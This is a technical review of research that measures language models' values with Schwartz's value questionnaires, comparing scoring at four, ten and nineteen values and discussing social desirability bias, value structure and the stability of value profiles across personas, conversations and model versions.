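All four models from August 2023 also scored low on face, which the ten basic values leave out. At four values, scoring one point below people on face lowers a model's self-enhancement score by a quarter of a point or its conservation score by a sixth, depending on which of the two includes face. Papers that group face differently could therefore describe the same answers as less ambitious or less conservative.

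The question format also affects results at four values. In Hyland and colleagues' averages, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.01 points above the human medians on self-transcendence in the one-shot format, but 0.67 above them in conversation. The gap shrank by a third even though the model's self-transcendence scores before centring were equally high in both formats.

Researchers sometimes summarise a whole profile as a distance from people, by squaring the differences on all values, adding them up and taking the square root. *Do LLMs Have Values?* does this with ten values. GPT-5 is 0.97 from the average person in its results and Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.61, compared with a typical distance of 0.53 between people. Such rankings can depend on the number of values, as two invented models show:

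| Difference from people | Distance at 19 | Distance at 10 | Distance at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: both kinds of benevolence 0.6 higher, both kinds of power 0.6 lower | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Model B: societal security and conformity–rules 0.7 higher, personal security and conformity–interpersonal 0.7 lower | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |

Model B's value profile is further from people's than model A's at nineteen values, but identical to people's at ten and four. Model A's distance from people also falls from nineteen values to ten and from ten to four, so distances from studies that use different resolutions aren't comparable.

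Fine differences are only useful if models can distinguish neighbouring values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked models which of the ten basic values a concrete situation expressed. The models' first choice was correct 68% of the time, and the correct value was among their top three 89% of the time. They often found the right part of the circle but confused similar values. Rating a portrait doesn't require naming its value, so the results don't carry over directly to questionnaires, but they suggest that a contrast between two neighbouring values calls for more caution than one between opposite sides of the circle. Chetvergov and colleagues also found that the confusions can bias profiles of higher-order values, so coarser scores don't fully solve the problem.

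### Socially desirable answers

A simpler explanation for all these profiles is that models give the answers that make the best impression, such as claiming to care about everyone and denying any wish to control people. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. Schwartz's answer scale already allows for people's general tendency to think well of values, since four of its six options express some similarity to the portrait and two express dissimilarity.

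There is good evidence that desirability affects models' answers to questionnaires in general. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, emotions and values. A single dimension accounted for 47% of the differences between models' questionnaire scores. People then rated the content of 289 items. The dimension ranged from models that tended to endorse statements about feelings and inner experience to models that tended to endorse socially desirable statements. Models from the same company could be far apart. For example, GPT-5.4 was near the middle, while GPT-5.4-Pro was at the extreme for giving desirable answers and claiming little inner experience.

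Both tendencies could affect a Schwartz profile. A model that avoids claiming feelings may score low on hedonism, stimulation, face and ambition. Giving socially desirable answers would raise scores on universalism and benevolence and lower scores on power. Together, the two tendencies would produce something close to the usual profile, even in a model without stable priorities. But desirable answers may also be accurate, since companies train models to be helpful and considerate. The questionnaire alone can't show which models behave as they describe themselves.

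One of the PVQ-40 prompts in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) states that there are no right or wrong answers and that the model's goal is to be truthful. It also states that the evaluation concerns the values behind the model's behaviour. This could undermine the request for truthfulness, since earlier research on personality tests found that models give more desirable answers when they can recognise an evaluation.

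Does scoring more values help? Suppose that desirability adds to each score in proportion to how good the portraits sound:

cᵢ = vᵢ + b(dᵢ − d̄)

Here cᵢ is the centred score for value i, vᵢ is what the score would be without the bias, dᵢ is the desirability of the value's portraits, d̄ is the average desirability of all portraits, and b is the strength of the bias. The gap between two values is then

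cᵢ − cⱼ = (vᵢ − vⱼ) + b(dᵢ − dⱼ)

If b is 0.5 and caring portraits are two points more desirable than power portraits, the bias adds one point to the gap between their scores. If caring and dependability portraits differ by only 0.1 in desirability, it adds 0.05. As with other shared errors, combining the values of self-transcendence doesn't remove the bias.

Nineteen scores can contain the same social desirability bias as four, but they let researchers compare values of similar desirability, such as two kinds of benevolence or two kinds of security. A consistent difference between two such values is harder to attribute to that bias. Before relying on such a difference, researchers would need to have people rate the desirability of the portraits, because two parts of one value, such as power–dominance and power–resources, may not sound equally good.

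Finer scoring also can't show a model's priorities when the model gives the top answer to every desirable portrait. GPT-4o-mini nearly did this for universalism–concern and universalism–tolerance, so splitting universalism can't show which of the two it would put first.

Making a model choose between portraits could separate them. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested this approach on personality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They gave nine models the same 50 invented personas and told the models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress shifted the personality scores a lot. The shift was much smaller when the same 60 statements were arranged in 30 pairs, matched to sound about equally good, and the models chose which statement was more accurate and by how much. The scores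 from these pairs still largely recovered the intended personas.

Matched pairs seem well suited to measuring priorities among Schwartz's values. For example, a test could pair a portrait about caring for friends with an equally desirable one about tolerating strangers. But forced choices can introduce their own biases. *GYROval* cites experiments in which models favoured an option because of its label or position, so each pair would need to appear in both orders.

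## Whether values group together in models as they do in people

Averaging several values into one score makes sense only if they tend to move together. Cieciuch and colleagues give a good reason to expect this in people: behaviour that expresses one value usually expresses its neighbours on the circle too. Someone who wants more novelty will often want more independence, so one score for openness to change describes both reasonably well. If the two moved in opposite directions in a language model, the average would describe neither.

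The loss can be calculated. For n values that vary equally, with an average correlation of ρ between them, the share of their squared change that an average keeps is typically

share kept = [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

The average of five uncorrelated values keeps a fifth of the change. If the values have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average keeps 60%, and it keeps all of the change only if they are perfectly correlated.

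### Comparing maps of values

Researchers test whether values group together by correlating each value with every other across many respondents. Nineteen values make 171 pairs, which are hard to read in a table, so researchers usually turn the correlations into a map with multidimensional scaling, as Schwartz did for people. To compare a model's map with the human one, they use Procrustes analysis, which turns and shifts one map until it lies as closely as possible over the other. They then add up the squared distances between matching points. A total of 0 would mean the maps are identical.

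The correlations behind the circle can be weak. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, rated the values that participants showed in conversations. The average correlation fell steadily from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposing ones.

The method needs respondents who differ from one another. People differ naturally, but with a model the researcher must choose what to vary, and this choice largely determines what the map means.

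### Six models and five prompts

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Newer models have since replaced all six. Each prompt contained all 57 items, and each model answered each of five kinds of prompt 300 times, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire and its instructions. The other four asked the model to answer as somebody:

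- a person with a random age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character that the model had invented in two or three sentences
- a person with a given title and surname
- a person who holds one particular value, which Rozen and colleagues call value anchoring

For value anchoring, they took a phrase for each value from a different questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws" for conformity–rules, so the prompt didn't repeat the items that the model was about to rate. (Their list gives the phrase about money to power–dominance and the one about authority to power–resources, apparently by mistake. The two are neighbours, so a swap would hardly affect the map.)

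The table shows the distance from the human map at a temperature of 0.

| Model | Basic | Demographic details | Invented character | Name | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
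| Gemma 2 27B | None | None | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

At temperature 0, value anchoring came closest to the human map in every row. At 0.7, demographic details did slightly better for Gemma 2 27B (0.15 against 0.17), and an invented character did equally well for GPT-4 (0.22). The basic prompt was the worst at temperature 0 for all five models that have a figure for it, but at 0.7 it was clearly the worst only for GPT-4 and the two Gemma models.

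The models resembled people more often in the order of their average scores. Many combinations of model and prompt had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the human order, and value anchoring gave 0.75 to 0.85. The clearest exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which ranked conformity–rules first and benevolence–caring eighteenth, while people ranked them sixteenth and first. An average order close to the human one can also hide a lack of variation. When GPT-4 answered under different names at a temperature of 0, six of its values had the same centred average, 0.66, as would happen if it gave nearly all of those items the top answer.

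### The wave around an anchor

Rozen and colleagues then looked at why anchoring works so well. They lined up the results so the anchored value was always at position zero, then averaged the scores over all nineteen anchors. The anchored value scored highest and its neighbours almost as high. Scores fell towards the far side of the circle, then rose again. The curve looked like a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

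Other ways of pushing a model towards one value have similar effects on its other values. In *Value Portrait* (2025), steering GPT-4o towards power raised its achievement score by 0.49 and lowered its universalism score by 1.10. The personas in the study by Hyland and colleagues also clustered along Schwartz's circle.

A wave of this kind is enough to produce the whole map. Suppose that a persona anchored at angle θₐ gives value i the score

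sᵢ = mᵢ + A·cos(θᵢ − θₐ)

where mᵢ is the model's usual score for that value, θᵢ is the value's position on the circle and A is the height of the wave. If the anchors are evenly spaced, the correlation between values i and j across the personas is

rᵢⱼ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Two neighbours among the nineteen values would correlate at 0.95, and two values on opposite sides at about −0.99. Random variation between runs would pull these correlations towards zero. The model's usual scores no longer appear in the formula, so a model that normally scores highest on power would produce the same circle as one that normally scores lowest on it.

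### Why the circle may belong only to the personas

Finding Schwartz's circle across personas therefore shows that a model can predict how someone who cares about rules would answer questions about tradition or adventure. This ability is useful for simulating a varied group of people. The finding doesn't show how the model's values are related when it has no persona, or which of them would change in a new version.

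The distance from the human map with the basic prompt is weak evidence that the unprompted model has no such structure, because that prompt produced very little variation. A correlation calculated from 300 nearly identical profiles depends on whatever small differences remain, such as those between the male and female versions of the portraits. If a model gave one fixed profile for each version, every correlation would be 1, −1 or undefined. Gemma 2 27B has no figure for the basic prompt at a temperature of 0 because some of its values didn't vary at all. Models also gave inconsistent answers to items about the same value, which is a much better reason for doubt. In the 2024 version of their paper, Rozen and colleagues concluded partly from this inconsistency that models "cannot be treated as 'individuals' holding a coherent set of value priorities".

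A person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times in one afternoon might produce a map with just as little structure, even if their priorities were ordinary. So the results from the basic prompt don't settle whether values group together in models as they do in people.

The questionnaire's format matters less here than it did for Cronbach's alpha. When Rozen and colleagues gave the Llama models the items in sequence, the distances with value anchoring stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. This makes sense because the answers in a run share an anchor, which can link them even if the model's earlier answers aren't in its context.

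### Correlations across four models

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues didn't use personas. They correlated the ten basic values across the 40 runs of their four models from 2023. These are the correlations between values that belong to the same higher-order value:

| Higher-order value | Correlations within it |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction and stimulation −0.47, self-direction and hedonism −0.46, stimulation and hedonism 0.78 |
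| Conservation | Security and conformity −0.46, security and tradition −0.41, conformity and tradition 0.62 |
| Self-enhancement | Power and achievement −0.07 |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence and universalism 0.45 |

Five of the eight correlations are negative, and the average of all eight is zero. Centring ten scores would lower the correlations by only about 0.1, far too little to explain figures like −0.47.

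As a result, a broad score can be a poor guide to a value it includes. If the three openness values varied equally and counted equally, self-direction would correlate with the openness score at just 0.04, while stimulation and hedonism would each correlate with it at 0.80. If self-direction counted double, as it does when a researcher averages the refined values, the correlations would be 0.55 for self-direction and about 0.43 for each of the other two. Either way, a run with a high openness score could easily have a low score for self-direction. Similarly, security would correlate with the conservation score at only 0.08 under equal weights.

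Hadar-Shoval and colleagues nevertheless judged that the answers had construct validity, meaning that they reflected the structure the theory describes. They cited strong correlations such as the positive one between conformity and tradition and the negative one between hedonism and tradition, which do fit the circle. But their list of results "similar to" Schwartz's model also includes a correlation of −0.55 between benevolence and conformity, which are fairly close together on the circle. Self-direction and conformity, which should conflict, correlated at 0.20.

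They also ran a separate factor analysis for each value, which can show whether the items for security belong together but not whether security belongs with tradition. Even within single values, the results were mixed. The factor model for benevolence produced no solution, three others couldn't be tested, and those for power and universalism failed to meet at least one of the researchers' own standards.

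The table doesn't show, though, that self-direction and stimulation conflict within a language model. Scores differed much more between the four models than between runs of the same model, so the correlations mostly compare four averages. GPT-3.5 was the exception on both self-direction and societal security, so it may account for much of the −0.59 correlation between self-direction and security. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 with 40 independent respondents, but 0.95 with four.

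The table is weak evidence about models in general, but it is a strong reason not to compare these four models on openness to change, because that score averages values on which they differ in opposite directions.

### The circle in the wording of the items

Part of the circle is already present in the language of the questionnaire. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) turned each of the 57 items into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then treated the numbers as though they were answers from thousands of respondents, without asking a model to answer any of the items.

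Raw embeddings of questionnaire items are all fairly similar because the items share so much grammar and vocabulary. Pellert and colleagues removed the common part by subtracting the average embedding of all 57 items, much as centring subtracts a respondent's mean answer from each of their answers. Subtracting the average makes some negative correlations inevitable, so the informative result is which values are opposed.

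With the best of five embedding models, the three items for each value had an average alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.70 in people. The other four models averaged between 0.57 and 0.67, and random numbers gave about −0.05. Humility had the lowest alpha, as it does in people. Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations from the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with the human ones, accounting for 55% of the variation. The two-dimensional maps of the values from the embeddings and from people also matched fairly well, with congruence coefficients of 0.88 and 0.82 for the two dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match.

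Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding models may have seen the questionnaire in training, but they doubt that this explains much. If they are right, a model can reproduce much of Schwartz's circle just by recognising which sentences have similar meanings. A circle in a model's answers would then be weak evidence that the model has organised priorities.

### The circle inside the model

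Some researchers look for the circle in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They find a direction in the activations for each value, then check whether compatible values have similar directions.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, did this for twenty values, Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity, using about 26,000 sets, each with a question and two contrasting answers. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which had only been through its initial training, the similarities between directions correlated at up to 0.51 with those the circle predicts. In the version trained to follow instructions, the kind people chat with, the highest correlation was 0.33. The score for how well the directions matched Schwartz's broader groups was also lower in that version, at 0.21 compared with 0.39 in the base version.

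These figures come from methods that average over many contrasting answers. Three other methods, which search directly for a direction that produces the desired output, steered the model about as well, but the directions they found bore almost no relation to the circle. This matters for coarse scoring because it suggests that raising one value may or may not raise its neighbours, depending on how somebody changes the model.

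An earlier study, *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025), found that basic values in the same higher-order group tended to have similar directions. Some values that should conflict, such as security and self-direction, also tended to have similar directions.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* bears more directly on personas. It compared the directions for values that models express when told to prioritise them with the directions for values they express unprompted. The value directions reproduced the correlations that Schwartz's theory predicts. The two kinds of direction overlapped, but each also had parts that the other lacked, so results from personas may carry over only partly to the unprompted model.

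### Sorting statements into columns

Rating scales let a respondent rate every item as important. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a card-sorting method that prevents this. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of places in each column. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, which produced 240 sorts in total.

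The people's sorts revealed three shared viewpoints, which the researchers used to make a map of the statements. They made a map for each model from its ten runs and compared the two in two ways. One score, φ, is the correlation between the maps after alignment. The other, ρ, shows whether statements that are far apart on one map are also far apart on the other. These are some of the results at a temperature of 0:

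| Model | Agreement between runs | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | Undefined | Undefined |

This table contains the highest φ and ρ in the study, but neither is high. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking every time, yet its map had almost nothing in common with the human one. Qwen3-32B's responses never varied, so no map could be made from them.

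The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the human map comes from differences between people's viewpoints, while a model's map comes from differences between runs of one prompt. Those differences may be little more than noise, and there is no reason to expect noise to form a circle. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints. Across models and temperatures, the correlation with the closest viewpoint had a median of only 0.14 and never exceeded 0.33, so the models' priorities did differ from people's on this task.

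Wording may account for some of that, since rankings that change a lot when the prompt is reworded can hardly match people's closely. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other.

The statements cover the circle unevenly. Forty-two are about universalism–concern, and none are about stimulation, humility or power–resources. So the study can't test whether nineteen values group into four, but it does show that even a single model matched people more closely in some regions of the circle than in others.

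### Mistaking one value for another

Scores for two values can also correlate because a model fails to tell the values apart. Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish values in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each basic value. Two people labelled every text as a check. The models, 20 in the main analysis, often confused similar values.

In 50.9% of their errors, the models chose a value adjacent to the correct one. If the errors had depended only on each model's overall tendency to choose certain labels, the figure would have been 24.4%. Many of the errors ran in one direction. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. The mistake was typically to treat concern for everyone as kindness between individuals.

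That mistake disappears at four values, because both values belong to self-transcendence. Other mistakes remain. Models mistook security for power more than four times as often as expected, and this error moves a text from conservation to self-enhancement. Of all the errors, 55.5% crossed a boundary between higher-order values. Combining the ten values into four raised accuracy only from 68% to 82%, and the resulting profile overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

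People found the task hard too, and the two annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts. But the model's difficulty makes it harder to tell which values group together. A high correlation between universalism and benevolence would normally support a single score for self-transcendence, but if the model can't reliably distinguish the two values, the correlation may mean that it has treated two questions as one.

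### When four scores can stand for nineteen

Values can be grouped only if they vary together across whatever the researcher is comparing, such as personas or model versions. Value anchoring gives reasonable support for grouping them when comparing personas. Correlations across personas are not relevant to a comparison of two versions of a model, for which the researcher would need to see how the nineteen scores changed across many versions. Four models are too few, as the table from Hadar-Shoval and colleagues shows.

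Even in a perfect circle of nineteen equally spaced values, five neighbours have an average correlation of 0.75, and averaging them keeps about 80% of the squared change, so 80% is a sensible ceiling for self-transcendence. Averaging the three openness values in the 2023 models would keep about 30%, slightly less than if they were uncorrelated.

A good average correlation isn't sufficient either, because one value can fail to correlate with the rest of its group while the others correlate strongly. Each value should correlate positively with the average of the *others* in its group, since including the value itself would inflate the correlation. Self-direction in the 2023 models fails this check however the others are weighted, because it correlates negatively with both of them.

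Finally, a rule that held for earlier models may not hold for the next one, because its training could separate two values that used to move together. With the PVQ-RR, researchers can check this using the answers they already have. The broad score is a fair summary if the values in a group have moved in the same direction by similar amounts. Otherwise, the researcher should report each value separately.

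## Stability of values across contexts, personas and versions

Most value profiles come from one short prompt, but people use models in long conversations, ask them to play characters and switch to new versions every few months. Researchers have tested how stable the profiles are across these changes. Their results depend on the model, the number of values they score and which of two measures of stability they use.

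### Ipsative and rank-order stability

Suppose that a model plays three characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. Each one answers the questionnaire twice, once after a conversation about grammar and once after telling a joke. These are invented centred scores for three of the ten values:

| Character | Benevolence | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 1.2, then 0.9 | 0.1, then 0.3 | −1.5, then −1.4 |
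| Frodo | 1.0, then 1.0 | 0.3, then 0.2 | −1.7, then −1.3 |
| Gimli | 0.8, then 1.1 | 0.4, then 0.1 | −1.2, then −1.5 |

Ipsative stability compares the values within a row. All three characters put benevolence first, security second and power third on both occasions, so their ipsative stability is 1.

Rank-order stability compares the characters within a column. On benevolence, Gandalf moves from first to third, Gimli from third to first, and Frodo stays second. With three respondents, Spearman's correlation is 1 − Σd²/4, where d is each respondent's change in rank, so here it is 1 − 8/4 = −1. The order also reverses on security and power, even though the same answers are perfectly stable by the other measure.

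Rank-order stability can also stay high while ipsative stability falls. If the second conversation had only lowered each character's benevolence score by 1.2 points, the characters would keep their order on every value, and rank-order stability would be 1. But security would move above benevolence in all three profiles, and ipsative stability would fall to 0.5.

Someone who uses a single assistant will mostly care about ipsative stability. Rank-order stability matters more to a social scientist who simulates a population, because it shows whether the simulated people keep the same order relative to one another on each value.

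### Five conversation topics

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) used the PVQ-40 to measure both kinds of stability across ten values in 21 models. The models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are out of date.

A second copy of the same model played a human user. The researchers wrote its first message, which set the topic: checking a sentence's grammar, telling a joke, writing a poem, the Battle of Hastings or a chess opening. After the two copies exchanged three messages, the model answered one questionnaire item. The researchers returned to the same point in the conversation for each of the 40 items, so no answer could influence another.

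The ipsative stability figures come from models without a persona. The rank-order figures come from models playing 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 famous people, such as Rosa Parks and Winston Churchill. Each figure is an average over all pairs of topics, and the rank-order figures are also averaged over the ten values. The table shows two of the most stable models alongside people from two long-term studies.

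| Respondents | Ipsative | Rank-order |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.43 (Tolkien), 0.50 (famous people) |
| Qwen-72B | 0.73 | 0.24 (Tolkien), 0.46 (famous people) |
| People from age 10 to 12 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| People from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Other models did worse. The chat version of Llama 2 70B had an ipsative stability of 0.47, and its base version had 0.17. Every model fine-tuned for instructions or chat had higher ipsative stability than its base version, but the pattern was less consistent for rank-order stability. Kovač and colleagues suggest that training a model to avoid unwanted behaviour may make it worse at playing villains.

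The comparison with people favours the models. The people were children and young adults who were still developing, and they answered the questionnaires two or eight years apart. The models played established characters such as Gandalf, and only the topic changed between questionnaires. The mix of heroes and villains probably also helps, because a rank order is easier to preserve when the respondents' values are far apart. The models' rank order was still less stable than people's, which makes that result convincing. But Mixtral's ipsative score of 0.84 doesn't show that its priorities are as stable as a person's.

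The researchers then lengthened the conversations for Mixtral, the most stable model. When it played Tolkien's characters, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43. Ipsative stability was high and hardly changed.

### Why the two measures disagreed

Both results come from the same ten values, so the number of values can't explain the disagreement. A simple model can. Suppose that each score is the sum of three parts: a profile that all the characters share, a part specific to the character and a part specific to the conversation. If their variances are C, P and E, and the parts are independent, then roughly

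rank-order stability = P/(P + E)

ipsative stability = (C + P)/(C + P + E)

The shared profile is missing from the first formula because it raises or lowers every character equally. In the second formula it can dominate.

If C is 4 and E is 1, a rank-order stability of 0.42 requires P to be about 0.72, which makes ipsative stability 0.83. If the differences between characters shrink by half, P falls to a quarter of its size, 0.18. Rank-order stability then drops to 0.15, while ipsative stability only falls to 0.81. These values of C and E are invented, but the result is close to what happened to Mixtral.

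Kovač and colleagues found direct evidence for this explanation. They estimated Mixtral's neutral profile by giving it the questionnaire without a persona or a conversation. As conversations grew longer, the profiles of the characters, including Gandalf and Sauron, came to resemble this neutral profile, whose priorities stayed much the same.

Each conversation also changed the order of the characters. The orders after different topics differed from one another even more than they differed from the order without any conversation. In the formula, E probably grew while P shrank.

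Later evidence on personas is more encouraging, but it comes from a different kind of questionnaire. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested newer models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, with personas meant to show a characteristic weakly, moderately or strongly. The models kept the three levels distinct in separate conversations. Self-ratings varied most for moderate personas, with a standard deviation of 3.99, compared with 1.51 for weak personas and 2.59 for strong ones.

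### Hundreds of random personas

If models tend to return to a default profile, that tendency should also be visible across many personas. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, tested this with the PVQ-RR and seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They gave each model 200 personas with randomly assigned characteristics such as age, religion, job and country, then repeated the experiment with two more sets of 200. They scored ten values, although the PVQ-RR supports nineteen.

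For every model, the average profiles from the three sets correlated at more than 0.99. Lee and colleagues interpret this as inertia, a default orientation that personas don't override. But averages over 200 respondents would agree almost as well if the personas had a large effect. If individual scores on each value had a standard deviation of one point, the averages would have a standard error of only 0.07. GPT-4o's ten averages have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so two sets should correlate at roughly

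0.7²/(0.7² + 0.07²) = 0.99

Two random samples of 200 people could agree just as closely, even though people's values differ a lot.

The published averages do contain better evidence of inertia. They differ so little between sets that GPT-4o's personas probably had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a typical value. For comparison, people's tradition scores in the 2012 data had a standard deviation of 1.12. Individual answers were also concentrated, with about 60% of responses to an item falling on a single option. (This average includes a second questionnaire, on moral judgments. The researchers calculated their formal inertia index only for that questionnaire, so it doesn't apply to Schwartz's values.)

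The personas affected some values. In three models with detailed records, the average tradition score ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. Religion had a large effect on tradition (a Cohen's d of 1.42 standard deviations) but a small one on universalism (0.32). The persona's sex had almost no effect on any value.

Averages can hide even this response to religion. In six of the seven models, tradition was lowest in the third set of personas, a difference that the correlations above 0.99 do not show. A likely reason is that this set happened to contain fewer religious people.

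Scoring four values would weaken the effect further. If the non-religious and Orthodox personas differed only on tradition, their 1.84-point gap on that value would shrink to about 0.37 points on conservation.

One of the two studies found that personas are unstable and the other found that models are too stable, but both results would follow if a model has a strong default profile that personas change only weakly.

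### Changes after training and between versions

A new version of a model can differ from the old one in many ways at once, so it is hard to know what drift a measurement should detect. Experiments that deliberately change one value are more informative.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give one of the ten basic values a low rating. They wrote 594 short descriptions of the values, such as one about setting high standards and working to meet them, and asked each model to rate how strongly each description motivated it, from 1 to 6. They then changed every rating for the target value to 1, kept the rest, and trained the models on the result. They also trained a control version on the unchanged ratings, because training itself can alter a model's answers.

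On descriptions that the models hadn't seen in training, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon3, 2.39 in Llama 3.1 and 2.57 in Qwen3. Ratings for the other values changed by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18. The latter figures are averages of *absolute* changes, so random increases and decreases add up instead of cancelling out, and some of the apparent side effects may be noise.

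Nie and colleagues reported uncentred ratings, which avoided the spurious changes that centring would have created. If all six PVQ-RR items for security fell by 2.4 points, centring would make every other value appear to rise by 0.25, about as much as the other ratings changed in this experiment.

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) examined whether changing one of a model's values affects the others. They asked four models to judge actions in everyday scenarios before and after an intervention, mostly a prompt containing two, four or eight examples. Each judgment concerned one of 56 narrow values, and they averaged the scores to get one for each of ten broader values. They then correlated the changes in each pair of the ten values across scenarios and combined the correlations into one index.

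They conclude that values move together in structured ways, but the index for prompting was only 0.09 to 0.15. Their formula would give at least 1 if it included each value's correlation with itself, so they presumably left those out. In that case, an index of 0.12 means a typical pair of values correlated at only about 0.04, positive or negative. Noise in single judgments pulls correlations towards zero, so the true links may be stronger. Still, correlations this small are weak support for combining the ten values into four when measuring the effects of a prompt.

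The interventions also didn't always work. Prompts meant to reduce hedonism had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (a gain of 0.83 with eight examples) and almost none on GPT-4o-mini (0.06). Prompts meant to reduce stimulation moved GPT-4o-mini in the wrong direction. A study that uses an intervention to test a questionnaire therefore needs separate evidence that the intervention succeeded.

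A change of context can also move neighbouring values in opposite directions. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) gave models progressively harder moral dilemmas and scored their choices on ten values. For most models, the order of the values was nearly the same at each step, with universalism and benevolence usually at the top. But universalism tended to strengthen and benevolence to weaken. For example, Claude's universalism score rose from 0.268 to 0.339, and GLM-4-Air's benevolence score fell from 0.232 to 0.136. Both values belong to self-transcendence, so a single score for that group would hide part of the change. A rank correlation over the ten values would also hide it, because their order barely changed.

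There is less evidence about ordinary model versions. *STONIC* compared base and instruction-tuned versions in 13 model families on five outcomes. No difference was significant after correction for multiple tests (smallest adjusted p = 0.078). Many base models didn't answer in a usable format, so this is weak evidence that tuning leaves values unchanged. In *Value Portrait*, which again used ten values, models with stronger reasoning tended to show stronger ethical values across several families.

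The table compares the main studies.

| Study | What changed | Instrument | Values scored | Check on noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovač and colleagues | Topic and length of conversation | PVQ-40 | 10 | Five repeats, or 50 orders of the answer options | Depends on the model and the measure |
| Lee and colleagues | Persona | PVQ-RR | 10 | Three sets of 200 personas | Stable averages, but religion changes tradition |
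| Nie and colleagues | Training on one value | 594 new descriptions | 10 | Control version trained on unchanged ratings | Large change in the target, small changes elsewhere |
| Chen and Shen | Prompting or training on one value | Scenarios | 10, from 56 | Standard deviation of the index | Target usually changes, others also move |
| *STONIC* | Instruction tuning | Mostly dilemmas, with a separate PVQ-40 | 10 | One answer per question at temperature zero | No significant difference |

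These studies all use ten values, which is unsurprising, since Ye and colleagues found that Schwartz's ten values and their broader groups are the most common value framework in research on language models. None scores the same answers at four, ten and nineteen values to see whether the conclusion about drift changes, and none follows a model with memory through weeks of ordinary use.

Two other studies track change over time, but with different measures. *ValueFlow* (2026) follows 56 values from the SVS as models talk to one another. It uses ten yes-or-no questions for each value, and another model scores the answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures models' stances on topics such as immigration at many points during training. It records how large each shift is and how early in training it peaks, which a single before-and-after comparison would miss.

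*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* comes closest to comparing resolutions. It measured how well directions inside models match Schwartz's circle and found a better match with four values than with ten, which it attributes to noise in the finer values. But four points are easier to fit to a circle than ten, and the result describes the models' internal structure at one time, not changes in their answers.

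### Lessons from a study of people

Rahman and colleagues' experiment on 200 American adults is a useful example of how to measure a small change in values. Each participant gave written advice on three dilemmas and answered a third of the PVQ-RR after each one. Before writing about the second dilemma, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed AI-written text.

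The researchers measured how much each group changed from the first dilemma, then subtracted the change in the control group:

effect = (later score − first score) in the chat group − (later score − first score) in the control group

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as getting used to the questionnaire. Immediately after the conversations, people's priorities had shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values and away from social ones. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. The shift had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with AI.

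Average scores for openness to change and self-enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points between the three parts of the questionnaire, even when people's values had not changed. That difference is as large as the effect itself, and it could have looked like a change in values if everyone had answered the parts in the same order. The researchers varied the order and adjusted for the remaining differences.

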